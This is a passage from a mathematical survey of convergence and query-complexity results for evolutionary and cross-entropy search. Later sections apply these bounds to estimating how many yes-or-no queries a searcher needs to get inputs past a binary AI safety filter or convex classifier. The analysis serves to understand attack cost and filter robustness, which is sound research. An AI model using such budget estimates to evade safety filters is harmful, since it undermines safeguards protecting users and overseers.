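Σ [(1 − ρ_1)(1 − ρ_2)···(1 − ρ_t)]^L = ∞, summed over all rounds t.

Up to a constant factor, each term is a lower bound on the chance of sampling the optimum after t updates, even if every update so far moved the distribution away from the optimum. The condition is similar to the one Noonan and Zhigljavsky give for random searches in general, and neither involves the scores.

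The 2007 work left open whether a search could be certain to sample an optimum and still have its distribution converge. Wu and Kolonko found an update schedule that achieves both. The search makes full-size updates at increasingly long intervals, with tiny updates in between. In their example, the k-th full-size update is followed by a wait of (1 − ρ)^(−kL) rounds before the next. For L = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the second full-size update comes about 38,000 rounds after the first, and the third about 1.4 billion rounds after that.

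For problems where every string is allowed, the theorem guarantees with probability 1 that the search samples an optimum after finitely many rounds, that its distribution converges to a single string, and that the samples never freeze. Wu and Kolonko could not show that this string is optimal, and Krejca and Witt describe the result as convergence to a set of solutions that "may include optimal points". Someone who needs only one success can ignore where the distribution converges, but the theorem, like other convergence results, does not bound the number of queries needed.

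### Query bounds on OneMax and LeadingOnes

The average number of queries can be infinite even when most runs are short, so the runtime theorems for cross-entropy give bounds that hold with high probability. Wu and Kolonko proved the first such bound for constant ρ below 1, on LeadingOnes. Wu, Kolonko and Möhring improved that bound and proved one for OneMax in *Stochastic runtime analysis of the cross-entropy algorithm* (2017). In the table, ε is any small positive constant.

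| Function | Samples per round | Queries | Probability of success | Best bound for UMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeadingOnes (2014) | n^(2+ε) | n^(3+ε) | tends to 1 | O(n²) |
| LeadingOnes (2017) | at least of order n^(1+ε) | O(n^(2+ε)) | tends to 1 | O(n²) |
| OneMax (2017) | more than n^(1+ε) log n | slightly above n^(3/2) | tends to 1 faster than 1 − 1/n^c for any c | O(n log n) |

The first result also limits the share of samples that the search may select to the best 3.5% at ρ = 1/2 and to about one in 6 million at ρ = 0.1.

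The gap to UMDA comes largely from the sample sizes. In the OneMax proof, a single round uses more than n log n queries, so no analysis with that sample size could match UMDA's best bound. UMDA would also be slow with such large samples. If it keeps μ = n^(1+ε) log n strings per round and samples a fixed multiple of that number, its lower bound of Ω(μ√n) implies that it needs more than n^(3/2) queries. Large samples make genetic drift easier to control in the proof, but UMDA's bounds show that the search can succeed with far smaller ones. Krejca and Witt conjecture that the OneMax bound is not tight for ρ < 1 either.

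Lehre and Nguyen asked whether PBIL was slower than UMDA on LeadingOnes or the early bounds were too loose. Their bound for PBIL matches UMDA's and requires only on the order of log n samples per round. Their analysis uses the borders that let a search recover from drift, which the 2017 analysis did not, according to Krejca and Witt.

The match does not extend to all settings, because the theorem requires the selected share to stay below a limit that depends on ρ. No share satisfies this condition if ρ is 1/e (about 0.37) or less. At ρ = 1/2, the share can be at most about 0.3%. The explicit constants in the proof then multiply n² by at least 90,000, so at n = 1,000 the guarantee is about 90 billion queries.

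### The travelling-salesman analysis

*Stochastic Runtime Analysis of a Cross-Entropy Algorithm for Traveling Salesman Problems* (Wu, Möhring and Lai, 2016) studies round trips (tours) through n cities instead of bit strings. Its variant of the method sets ρ = 1, refits to the single best tour of each iteration, and keeps every probability between 1/(n(n − 2)) and 1 − 1/n. In the simplest problem studied, the cities form a ring, with neighbours at distance 1 and all other pairs at distance n, so the best tour follows the ring.

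The number of queries depends strongly on how the search builds a tour. With (ln n)² samples per round for n cities, the search needs n⁶(ln n)² queries if it chooses one city after another, and n³(ln n)³ if it chooses links between cities in any order. In both cases, the probability of failure shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. For 50 cities, the expressions give about 240 billion and 7.5 million queries, compared with 3 × 10⁶² possible tours.

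Wu and colleagues also show that the search by links almost certainly takes exponentially many rounds if it draws fewer than (ln n)/220 samples per round, where n is the number of cities. The algorithm keeps only the best tour of the latest round, so it loses progress whenever all new tours are worse. Near the optimum, each new tour has at least a constant chance of being worse, while its chance of being better is at most of order 1/√n. With so few samples, setbacks therefore outnumber improvements. However, (ln n)/220 exceeds 1 only when there are more than 10⁹⁵ cities, so the theorem describes how the runtime grows but doesn't apply to any problem that a computer could hold.

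The bounds rise quickly on harder maps. For cities at the corners of a convex polygon on an m × m grid, Wu and colleagues prove a bound of O(n³m^(5+ε)) queries for the search by links. If k more cities lie inside the polygon, the bound has an extra term of n^(3k)·m^ε, which grows like n⁹ when k = 3.

### Searching over real numbers

When searching over lists of real numbers, the cross-entropy method usually fits the mean and covariance of a normal distribution to the selected samples. *On the performance of the cross-entropy method* (Hu and Hu, 2009) studies the method's convergence and asymptotic rate using stochastic approximation, the theory of procedures that average noisy data step by step.

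The standard cross-entropy method can stop at a local optimum. *A Cross Entropy based Optimization Algorithm with Global Convergence Guarantees* (Joseph and Bhatnagar, 2018) makes three main changes to address this. Its algorithm, CE2-ND, updates its estimates with one or two samples per step instead of a large batch. It draws a fixed share of samples from the initial distribution, so it never stops exploring. It weights each selected sample by exp(r · score), so higher scores count for more.

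They prove that CE2-ND converges to the global optimum with probability 1, under strong assumptions:

- The score is twice continuously differentiable and has a single best point, inside a bounded region.
- The algorithm's estimates stay bounded, and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.
- The initial variance q and the weighting parameter r exceed certain thresholds. The theorem shows that these thresholds exist but does not give their values.
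- Some measure of distance to the goal falls along the algorithm's average direction of movement from every distribution except the one concentrated on the optimum.

The last assumption contains much of the conclusion, because it requires the average movement to lead to the right place. Someone who sees only a system's answers cannot check this assumption. The thresholds also matter in practice. On one test function, CE2-ND succeeded with r = 2 and q = 1, but it diverged with r = 1 and reached a suboptimal point with q = 0.8. The theorem does not give a convergence rate or the number of queries needed.

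### Why a "best share" needs graded scores

Joseph and Bhatnagar use the same test function to show how the standard method can stall. The score is 0 everywhere except on a narrow peak. Suppose the search selects the best tenth of its samples, but fewer than a tenth land on the peak. The threshold for selection is then 0, which every sample reaches, so the search selects them all. With an unlimited number of samples, its distribution never changes. CE2-ND avoids this by giving more weight to samples on the peak, but if no sample lands there, it weights all samples equally.

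With a finite number of samples, the distribution moves, but only by chance. An algorithm that must select exactly μ of several tied strings picks them at random, and refitting the distribution to them causes this random movement, called genetic drift.

In Rubinstein's network, the search could climb from 0.575 to 2 because there were route lengths in between. If the only scores are 0 for "blocked" and 1 for "allowed", there are no intermediate thresholds, so a threshold of 0 selects every sample and a threshold of 1 selects none until the filter allows one.

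## What do evolution strategies guarantee, and on which functions?

Many theorems about evolution strategies bound how fast the search converges to a minimum, whereas most convergence proofs for the cross-entropy method do not. On bowl-shaped functions, the distance to the minimum shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round, so the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. On functions with several minima, the guarantee holds only if the search starts close to one of them, which may be a poor one. None of these theorems bounds how long a search takes to get near a good minimum.

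The convention in this literature is to minimise, so lower scores are better below. The search has d variables, and the sampling distribution has mean m and spread σ, called the step size.

### How the search moves and resizes its steps

A (μ/μ_w, λ)-ES samples λ candidates per round and averages the μ best, using weights w_1, …, w_μ that add up to 1. In the version that Gissler analysed in 2026, each round has three steps:

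1. Draw λ random directions U_1, …, U_λ, each a list of d independent standard normal numbers, and submit the candidates m + σU_i.
2. Rank the candidates and average the directions of the μ best: Y = w_1U_(1) + … + w_μU_(μ), where U_(1) belongs to the best candidate.
3. Move the mean to m + cσY, and multiply σ by exp[(|Y|²/(d|w|²) − 1) / (2D)].

The constant c is a learning rate, D is a damping parameter, and |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. If the ranking were unrelated to the directions, |Y|² would average d|w|², and log σ would not change on average. The search takes larger steps when Y is longer, which means the best candidates lie in similar directions, and smaller steps when Y is shorter, which means their directions partly cancel. With D = 50, σ grows by 1% if |Y|² is twice d|w|², and shrinks by 1% if the directions cancel completely.

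The (1+1)-ES is simpler: it submits one candidate per round and moves there unless the score is worse. *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES on Locally Strongly Convex and Lipschitz Smooth* (Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) studies a form in which σ grows after each success and shrinks after each failure. Under the common "one-fifth rule", the increase from one success cancels the decrease from four failures, so σ holds steady when a fifth of the candidates succeed.

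The most widely used evolution strategy is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation. Two Python versions together had more than 60 million downloads by March 2024, according to Gissler, Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES*. It samples from a normal distribution with covariance σ²C, where the matrix C lets the cloud of candidates stretch in some directions and narrow in others. The update is

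C ← (1 − c_1 − c_μ)·C + c_1·ppᵀ + c_μ·M.

The matrix M is a weighted average built from the steps to the best candidates of the latest round. Like the cross-entropy update, it comes from a maximum-likelihood fit to the selected samples. The vector p, called a cumulation path, is a running average of the mean's recent moves. A second path controls σ. If successive moves point the same way, this path is long and σ grows, because fewer, larger moves would have covered the same distance.

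### Turning a search into a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Touré, Auger and Hansen (2021) used Markov chains to prove linear convergence of evolution strategies in *Global linear convergence of Evolution Strategies with recombination on scaling-invariant functions*, building on earlier work on simpler strategies. The difficulty is that m and σ never settle into a stable pattern, because in a successful run σ and the distance to the optimum x* both shrink toward zero. Their ratio can settle, however. The proof therefore follows the normalised position

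z_t = (m_t − x*) / σ_t,

which measures how many step sizes separate the mean from the optimum.

The distance |m_t − x*| equals σ_t·|z_t|. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of rounds gives

(1/t)·log|m_t − x*| = (1/t)·log σ_0 + (1/t)·Σ log(σ_(k+1)/σ_k) + (1/t)·log|z_t|,

where the sum runs over the first t rounds. The first term on the right vanishes as t grows. If z_t settles into a stationary distribution, meaning that its long-run probabilities stop changing, then the last term vanishes too. The middle term is the average change in log σ per round, and by a law of large numbers it approaches its average under the stationary distribution. That average is −CR, so CR is the convergence rate.

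To show that z_t settles, the proof must rule out that it drifts to infinity. When |z_t| is large, the candidates cover a region that is tiny compared with the distance to the optimum, where the function looks like a plain slope. If σ grows on average on a slope, it catches up with the distance and |z_t| falls. Whether σ grows depends on the weights and the number of samples. For a search that keeps only its best candidate, the condition is that the square of the smallest of λ standard normal numbers averages more than 1. This average is exactly 1 with two samples and about 1.28 with three, so the condition requires at least three samples.

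The proof also has to show that the chain can reach every region of its state space and does not cycle through regions in a fixed order. Gissler and colleagues needed a separate paper to prove this for CMA-ES.

A stationary distribution implies convergence only if the average change in log σ is negative. If the average change were positive, the search would move away from the optimum at a steady rate. Gissler showed in 2026 that the average change is negative on every quadratic bowl if the learning rate c is small enough and the product cD is large enough.

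### Why the function must look the same at every scale

The chain argument works only if the next z depends on the current z and fresh random numbers, not on σ. But σ affects where the search places its candidates, and so can affect how they rank. The ranking doesn't depend on σ if scaling all distances from x* by the same factor never changes which of two points scores better. Functions with this property are called scaling-invariant. They include round and elongated bowls and some non-convex functions, but none with more than one local minimum.

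The Rastrigin function, a standard test function with many local minima, lacks this property. With one variable it is f(x) = 10 + x² − 10·cos(2πx), and its minimum is at 0. Since f(1) = 1 and f(0.5) = 20.25, the point 1 is better than 0.5 even though it is farther from the minimum. Halving both points gives 0.5 and 0.25, and now the nearer point is better, because f(0.25) is about 10.06. A search on this function can therefore rank its candidates differently at different step sizes, even if z is the same.

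### From spheres to ellipsoids

The main theorems cover either a simple algorithm on a fairly broad class of functions or a practical algorithm on a narrow class. Morinaga and colleagues report that Akimoto and colleagues proved the sphere result in the table. The CMA-ES result appears in Gissler's 2024 talk, *Convergence analysis of CMA-ES*. Rates are per query for the (1+1)-ES and per round for the others.

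| Search | Functions | Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES | Sphere (the score depends only on the distance to the optimum) | Θ(d·log(R/ε)) queries on average to get from distance R to within ε | Akimoto and colleagues |
| (1+1)-ES | Curvature between L and U around the optimum | Rate at most 1/d and, for large d, at least of order L/(dU) | Morinaga and colleagues |
| (μ/μ_w, λ)-ES | Smooth scaling-invariant functions with one optimum | Log distance changes at a constant average rate, whose sign the theorem leaves open | Touré and colleagues |
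| CMA-ES | Ellipsoidal functions | Linear convergence, at the same rate for every ellipsoid | Gissler (2024) |

Morinaga and colleagues used drift analysis for the result in the second row. The score hardly improves while σ is far too large or far too small, so they added a penalty for a badly adjusted σ to the logarithm of the score. The penalty falls when σ is too small, because many candidates succeed and σ grows, and also when σ is too large, because most candidates fail and σ shrinks. In between, the score itself improves. The combined measure therefore decreases in expectation from every state. This argument requires a single bowl around the optimum but not scaling-invariance.

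The search in this theorem does not use L or U, which is important for black-box search because someone who sees only answers does not know these constants. Analyses of other derivative-free methods often assume that the user can set parameters from such constants. The bound of order L/(dU) requires a target success rate between about 0.212 and 0.5, which narrowly excludes the usual target of one-fifth. In experiments with the one-fifth rule, the convergence rates still followed the predicted pattern.

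The upper limit on convergence speed has become tighter. *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (2021) proved a limit of (U/L)/(2(d − 3)) for quadratic functions, which permits very fast convergence when U/L is large. The newer limit, 1/d, does not depend on U/L. It follows from the fact that, on any function, a single step reduces the logarithm of the distance by at most 1/d on average, which also limits progress in finite runs. With 1,000 variables, 1,000 queries reduce the logarithm of the distance by at most 1 on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

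The CMA-ES proof must also control the shape of the sampling cloud. It divides the distance by both σ and the cloud's narrowest width, and tracks the resulting position and the cloud's relative shape. Gissler proved convergence on a round bowl, then extended the result to stretched bowls using affine invariance, which means that if someone stretches or rotates the function and adjusts the starting distribution to match, CMA-ES makes the same moves in the new coordinates. He also proved that C, suitably normalised, approaches the inverse of the matrix of curvatures on average. The cloud therefore becomes long in the directions where the function is flat, so the search behaves as if the stretched bowl were round.

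The long-run rate does not include the time CMA-ES needs to learn this shape. In the talk's example runs, CMA-ES needed about 250 rounds to bring the score on a round bowl down to roughly 10⁻¹⁴, and about 600 when the curvatures differed by a factor of a million. The matrix C has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, or about half a million for 1,000 variables, so CMA-ES has much more to learn in high dimensions.

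### Convergence to a local minimum

Gissler's November 2026 theorem extends the Markov-chain method to functions with several minima. For any failure probability ε, there are a radius r_ε and a step size s_ε such that a search starting within r_ε of a local minimum x*, with initial step size σ_0 at most s_ε, converges linearly to x* with probability at least 1 − ε. The convergence rate is the same as on the quadratic function that best fits the original function at x*.

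The theorem has several conditions:

- Near x*, the function has positive curvature in every direction, and the curvature changes smoothly. Elsewhere the function can have any shape.
- The search averages at most half of its samples, gives better candidates at least as much weight as worse ones, and increases σ on average on slopes.
- The learning rate c is small and the product cD is large. The theorem does not specify how small or how large. Gissler expects the result to hold for the usual settings too, based on numerical evidence.
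- The search does not adapt C and does not use cumulation paths, so the theorem does not apply to CMA-ES.

A normal distribution can produce arbitrarily long steps, so the search always has some chance of leaving the neighbourhood, and the guarantee therefore cannot hold with probability 1.

The proof compares two searches that use the same random numbers, one on the real function and one on its quadratic model. They make identical moves as long as they rank their candidates identically. The smaller σ is, the more closely the function resembles its model in the region the candidates cover. Unless the mean is very many step sizes away from x*, the probability that the rankings differ in a given round is at most κ·σ^(1/8) for small σ, where κ is a constant. On the model, σ shrinks geometrically, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite, and it is small if σ_0 is small. In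 that case, with high probability, the two searches make the same moves in every round, and the search on the real function converges at the same rate as the search on the model.

If the search starts many step sizes away from x*, the function is roughly linear over a single step at first, and σ grows until it is comparable to the distance to x*. During this phase, the mean could leave the neighbourhood of radius r around x*, with probability at most |m_0 − x*|²/r². Halving the starting distance therefore cuts this part of the failure bound to a quarter.

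These bounds are far too loose to give practical values for r_ε and s_ε. The constant κ is larger than λ·2^(d/2), which is 320 for ten samples and ten variables. For κ·σ^(1/8) to fall below 1%, σ would have to be smaller than about 10⁻³⁶.

Gissler first ran the search on the Rastrigin function with ten variables, using a step size of 0.01, c = 0.2 and D = 50. The search drew ten samples per round and averaged the best five, with weights ranging from 43% for the best to 4% for the fifth. He made 20 runs from a distance of 0.05 from the global minimum, and 20 from the same distance from a local minimum near (1, 1, 0, …, 0). In both cases, the search converged linearly to the nearby minimum at the rate predicted by the quadratic model. In a second experiment, he varied the starting distance and the initial step size, with 500 runs for each combination. The probability of reaching the global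 minimum stayed close to 1 as long as both were small.

The runs near (1, 1, 0, …, 0) show that the guarantee can be a disadvantage to the searcher. A search that starts close to that point with small steps converges to it with high probability, even though the point scores about 2 and the global minimum scores 0. The steps then shrink geometrically, and the search becomes less and less likely to find anything better.

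### From a rate to a number of queries

A search that closes the distance at a rate of CR per round needs about ln(F)/CR rounds to reduce it by a factor of F. If CR = 0.01 and each round uses ten queries, getting 1,000 times closer takes 6.9/0.01, or about 690 rounds and 6,900 queries. Gissler's experimental settings allow no faster rate than 0.01, because σ cannot shrink by more than 1% per round when D = 50, and in the long run the distance shrinks at the same rate as σ.

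Linear convergence is much faster than uniform random search. With ten variables, random search needs about 10 billion times as many samples to get ten times closer to the optimum, while an evolution strategy converging at the assumed rate needs about 2,300 additional queries for the same improvement. According to the book chapter *Theory of Evolution Strategies*, searches that use only rankings cannot converge faster than linearly.

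But the rate depends on the number of variables, d. Morinaga and colleagues measured the (1+1)-ES with up to 10,000 variables and found a rate of about 0.1/d per query on the sphere. At that rate, getting 1,000 times closer to the optimum takes about 69d queries, or 690 for 10 variables, 69,000 for 1,000 and 690,000 for 10,000. They also proved that the rate cannot exceed 1/d, so the search needs at least a tenth as many queries.

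The shape of the function can matter as much as the number of variables. On quadratic functions, the measured rate was always at least 0.1 times L divided by the sum of the curvatures in all d directions. For example, take 1,000 variables with curvatures of either 1 or 1,000:

- If only one direction has the higher curvature, the sum is 1,999, and getting 1,000 times closer takes at most about 138,000 queries.
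- If all but one do, the sum is 999,001, and the same improvement can take up to 69 million queries.

The ratio U/L is 1,000 in both cases, but the (1+1)-ES is much faster when only a few directions have high curvature. CMA-ES eventually avoids this slowdown by learning the function's shape, but no theorem in this group bounds how long the learning takes.

A query budget also has to include the search for a good starting point. Rastrigin's local minima lie close to the points with whole-number coordinates. If each of ten variables ranges from −5.5 to 5.5, the function has 11¹⁰ (about 26 billion) local minima, and only one is the global minimum. A random starting point has about a one in 26 billion chance of being closer to the global minimum than to any other. A search with large initial steps may pass over many poor minima, and evolution strategies often do well on such functions in practice.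 But Gissler's theorem covers only small initial steps, so it does not bound the number of queries such a search needs.

Most of these rates also describe only the long run. *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithms* (Ye, 2025) gives explicit query bounds that are not limited to the long run, for a simple search that uses only the ranking of its samples. These bounds are more useful for estimating how many queries a search needs, but they still depend on properties of the function that someone outside the system cannot see.

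### Numbers are not text

All of these theorems concern lists of real numbers, whereas a request to a chatbot is a sequence of symbols. A search over real numbers can keep halving its steps, but a search over text can't take a step smaller than one symbol. Converting lists of numbers into text, for instance by rounding, does not make the theorems apply. All lists that round to the same text receive the same score, so the score is constant over small regions and jumps at their edges. The local theorem requires curvature around a minimum, but the curvature of this score is zero almost everywhere.

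Evolution strategies use only the ranking of the scores, so the scale doesn't matter. If a system returned the square root of each positive score, the search would make the same moves. But if the system returns only "blocked" or "allowed", candidates that would have ranked differently by score can tie, and if every candidate in a round gets the same answer, the search has no ranking to use.

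## What is left of the guarantees when the answer is only yes or no?

If a filter allows only one input out of all possible inputs and answers only "blocked" or "allowed", no search can beat guessing at random without repeating a guess. Without scores to rank, EDAs, the cross-entropy method and evolution strategies move at random. But if the boundary between blocked and allowed inputs has a simple shape, a few hundred yes-or-no answers can be enough to evade the filter when inputs have 40 features.

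### From 39 queries to 550 billion

Suppose a filter allows exactly one of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and each string is equally likely to be that one. Identifying it takes n bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a search needs about n queries at least. Doerr states the bound exactly. If any string in a set S could be the only optimum, and each function takes at most k different values, the expected number of queries is at least

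⌈log_k |S|⌉ − 1.

For n = 40 and two possible answers, this is 39.

The proof treats a search as a tree in which each node is a query and each branch an answer. Any string could be the target, so every string must appear somewhere in the tree. With at most k branches per node, few strings fit near the root, and most lie at a depth of about log_k |S|. This argument covers searches that make no random choices, and Yao's minimax principle extends it to randomised ones. A randomised search's average number of queries on its worst target is at least the lowest average that a non-random search achieves on a random target.

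A search can come close to this bound only if the possible answers are about equally likely. If one player picks a whole number below 2⁴⁰ and the other asks "Is it larger than x?", each answer can halve the range, so 40 questions identify the number. If only one of 2⁴⁰ strings is allowed, the first answer is almost certain to be "blocked", so it provides only about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits of information on average.

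Functions with a single allowed string form the Needle class. Doerr gives its exact black-box complexity:

(2ⁿ + 1)/2.

In Needle, each "blocked" rules out only the string that the searcher submitted. The best strategy is therefore to try the strings in random order without repeating any. The target is equally likely to come up at any point, so the search takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ queries on average. For n = 40, that is about 5.5 × 10¹¹ queries, or 17 years at 1,000 queries per second. The same strategy works for every class of functions on n-bit strings, so no class can need more queries than Needle. Wang and colleagues point out that, by the theorem, no genetic algorithm or EDA can solve Needle in less than exponential time.

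Hiding the score makes OneMax much harder. With exact scores, 41 queries are enough to find a hidden 40-bit string. If the system reports only whether all 40 bits match, the problem becomes Needle. Doerr restates a general theorem that replacing scores with coarser ones never lowers the black-box complexity, as long as the same inputs remain optimal.

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of queries a searcher needs, even when the answers don't guide the search. Suppose a searcher has a list of 1,000 inputs, and at least one of them gets past every version of the filter that might be in use. Trying them in random order takes at most 500.5 queries on average to find one that gets through, however many inputs exist outside the list.

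The search also needs fewer queries when more inputs get past the filter. If a share p of the sampled inputs succeeds, random sampling needs 1/p queries on average, or 1,000 for p = 0.1%. It has about a 63% chance of succeeding within 1/p queries and a 99% chance within about 4.6/p. If the successful inputs follow no pattern, other methods can do little better. With M successful inputs among N, the best possible average is (N + 1)/(M + 1) queries, which equals the Needle value of (N + 1)/2 when M = 1.

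For a safety filter, p should count only inputs that get through and also serve the searcher's purpose, since a harmless question gets past almost any filter. The value of p also depends on how the searcher samples. Distribution-based search is meant to raise p by learning from the answers, which is impossible while every answer is the same. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) applies information theory to attacks on language models and finds that the number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the information each answer reveals.

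### What equal answers do to each kind of search

On Needle, every bit is neutral until the first success, meaning that its value doesn't change the answer, so only genetic drift moves an EDA's model. Krejca and Witt call a model "balanced" if it does not change on average when all scores are equal, and note that such models end at a corner of the search space, which is a single string. With n bits, all 2ⁿ corners are equally likely, so the chance of ending at the target is 2⁻ⁿ.

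The speed of this collapse depends on the update rule. Besides their K² result for the cGA, Doerr and Zheng prove that a neutral bit's frequency in UMDA takes on the order of μ rounds to reach 0 or 1. PBIL takes on the order of μ/ρ² rounds to begin sampling the same value for that bit forever.

For example, suppose UMDA searches for one string of 40 bits, drawing 100 samples per round and keeping 50. By a standard approximation from population genetics, a given bit's frequency takes about 69 rounds on average to reach 0 or 1. All 40 have done so after roughly 230 rounds, and every later query repeats the same string. In those 230 rounds the algorithm makes about 23,000 queries, and the chance that the target is among them is at most about one in 48 million.

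Borders at 1/n and 1 − 1/n prevent permanent collapse, but they do not make the search efficient. When all 40 frequencies are at a border, 36% of samples are copies of the same string, and most of the others differ from it in only one or two bits. The search keeps testing the same small neighbourhood while its frequencies drift slowly.

Larger populations delay the collapse. According to Krejca and Witt, Jonathan Shapiro proved that a class of EDAs including UMDA needs a population of at least order 2^(n/2)/√n to make genetic drift on Needle unlikely. Ignoring the constant factor, this is about 166,000 for n = 40. A rough calculation explains the exponent n/2. UMDA's model lasts for about μ rounds, and each round uses a fixed multiple of μ samples, so the search makes about μ² queries before it collapses. For the target to turn up in that time, μ² must be of order 2ⁿ. Even with such a population,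 the search still needs 5.5 × 10¹¹ queries on average, by the Needle theorem. Shapiro also estimated that PBIL's learning rate should be at most of order 2⁻ⁿ on Needle, compared with 1/√n on OneMax.

With constant smoothing, the cross-entropy method collapses as PBIL does, but if the smoothing parameter shrinks over time, the model can stay near its starting point indefinitely. Doerr and Zheng's argument bounds the probability that a neutral frequency stays within γ of 1/2 from below by

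1 − 2·exp(−γ²μ / (2·Σρ_t²)),

where ρ_t is the smoothing parameter in round t. With ρ_t = 1/(t + 1) and 100 selected samples, a given frequency stays between 0.25 and 0.75 forever with probability of at least 98%. This prevents a collapse, but a model that stays near 1/2 is close to random sampling.

Krejca and Witt describe other ways to keep the model near the centre. One rejects some updates so that every string is equally likely in the long run, and another adds a pull toward 1/2. Both counteract drift, but neither supplies the missing information about where the target is.

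Evolution strategies likewise get no information about direction when all candidates tie. The algorithm then chooses the "best" ones without regard to their positions, so the mean takes a random walk. By definition, the update rule leaves log σ unchanged on average in this case, and the tutorial *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) shows the same for CMA-ES.

σ still varies within a single run even when the average is unchanged. With the settings from Gissler's experiments (ten variables and a damping of D = 50), random selection changes log σ by about 0.0045 in a typical round. After 50,000 rounds, or 500,000 queries, these changes typically add up to about 1, so σ has grown or shrunk by a factor of about 2.7. In the (1+1)-ES, by contrast, σ grows in every round on a flat region because every candidate counts as a success.

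A searcher who needs only one allowed input has already found one by the end of the first round in which the answers differ, so that difference comes too late to guide the search.

### Larger targets and smaller plateaus

Theorists have calculated exact search times on flat functions for algorithms that store a single string. Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, studied an evolutionary algorithm that flips each bit with probability q. Its expected runtime on Needle is

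Σ C(n, j) / (1 − (1 − 2q)^j), summed over j from 1 to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of n positions. For n = 40 and the usual q = 1/n, this is about 1.7 × 10¹² queries, three times the optimum. With q = 1/2, each new string is completely random, and the figure falls to 1.1 × 10¹². On a flat function, the small steps that help a search climb a slope only cause it to revisit strings.

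A filter may also accept everything close enough to the target. Doerr and Kelley (2024), in *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem*, analysed a function that equals 1 for every string with at most k wrong bits and 0 for all others. Random local search flips one random bit per step. Before the first success it accepts every flip, since no string is better than any other. From a string with i correct bits, it needs on average

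Σ C(n, ≤ j) / C(n − 1, j) steps, summed over j from i to n − k − 1,

where C(n, ≤ j) counts the ways to choose at most j positions. The table compares this with random sampling for n = 40, starting from a random string.

| Wrong bits tolerated | Random sampling (1/p) | Random local search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 5 | 1.4 million | 2.3 million |
| 10 | 900 | about 3,000 |
| 15 | 13 | about 90 |

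Tolerating ten wrong bits out of 40 cuts the number of queries needed by a factor of about a billion. Local search does worse than random sampling on the larger targets because most of its steps lead away from them. For example, when 29 bits are correct, one short of success, 29 of the 40 possible flips make a correct bit wrong.

The effect of a larger target also depends on the length n of the string. If the function tolerates k wrong bits, where k is a fixed share of n below one half, the time is still exponential in n, of order 2ⁿ/C(n, k). For 1,000 bits and 400 tolerated errors, this is about 2 × 10¹⁰. When k differs from n/2 by at most a constant multiple of √n, the time is only of order n. A modest change in how much the filter lets through can therefore greatly change a budget estimate.

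A flat region around the target costs far less if the system returns useful scores elsewhere. Antipov and Doerr (2019), in *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateaus*, studied a function that equals OneMax except within distance k of the optimum, where all strings but the optimum receive the same score. For constant k of at least 2, their algorithm needs about

n^k / (k! · P)

queries, where P is the probability that a step flips between 1 and k bits. With 100 bits, k = 3 and one flip per step, this is about 167,000 queries, compared with 6 × 10²⁹ for Needle. The scores guide the search to the edge of the plateau, and only the last stretch is blind. On the plateau, the choice of step sizes matters only through P.

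Feedback on partial progress also reduces the number of queries needed. Doerr and Kelley's 2023 paper analyzes a version of LeadingOnes that divides the string into blocks and counts how many consecutive blocks, from the start, are entirely correct. For 1,000 bits in blocks of ten, their formula gives about 18 million queries at the best constant mutation rate. The number of queries grows exponentially with block length but only quadratically with string length. A binary safety filter provides neither scores outside the flat region nor a count of correct blocks, so these lower query counts do not apply to it.

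### Evasion with a simple boundary

A searcher may also have graded information that does not come from the filter. A spammer, for example, wants to get a message past a spam filter with as few changes as possible. The spammer learns from the filter only whether a version gets through, but can measure how far that version is from the original.

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek formalised this problem in 2005 and solved it for linear classifiers, which separate the two classes with a flat boundary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended Lowd and Meek's results to classifiers for which either the blocked or the allowed inputs form a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. These include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that allow everything inside a sphere and block the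 rest.

In this setting, an input is a list of D numbers, called features. The searcher starts with one allowed input and one blocked input, the one they would most like to use. The goal is to find an allowed input whose distance from the desired one is at most 1 + ε times the smallest distance possible for an allowed input.

The number of queries depends on D and on the precision required. If G is the ratio between the searcher's initial upper and lower bounds on the lowest cost, the precision enters through

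L = ⌈log₂(log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε))⌉.

For G = 1,000 and ε = 10%, L is 7. The weighted ℓ₁ cost in the table adds up the changes to all features, each multiplied by a weight. Euclidean cost is straight-line distance.

| Convex class | Cost | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Weighted ℓ₁ | At most L + 2D(2⌈√L⌉ + 1) |
| Blocked | Any convex cost | At least the larger of D and L, in the worst case |
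| Blocked | Euclidean | At least [(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D−2)/2), in the worst case |
| Allowed | Weighted ℓ₁ or Euclidean | Of order D⁵ up to logarithmic factors, with high probability |

With G = 1,000 and ε = 10%, the first row gives at most 567 queries for 40 features and about 14,000 for 1,000 features. These figures contain no hidden constants. The last row is also polynomial but much larger, since D⁵ is about 100 million for 40 features and 10¹⁵ for 1,000.

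The result depends strongly on the searcher's goal, as the third row shows. With the same filter, the same 40 features and the same precision, a searcher who measures cost by Euclidean distance needs at least 2.8 × 10¹⁴ queries in the worst case. To be sure that no lower-cost input gets through, the searcher must rule out allowed inputs in every direction around the desired one, and the number of directions to check grows exponentially with D. Nelson and colleagues prove exponential lower bounds for a family of costs between the Euclidean distance and the largest change to any single feature, and for some costs between ℓ₁ and Euclidean, provided ε is small enough.

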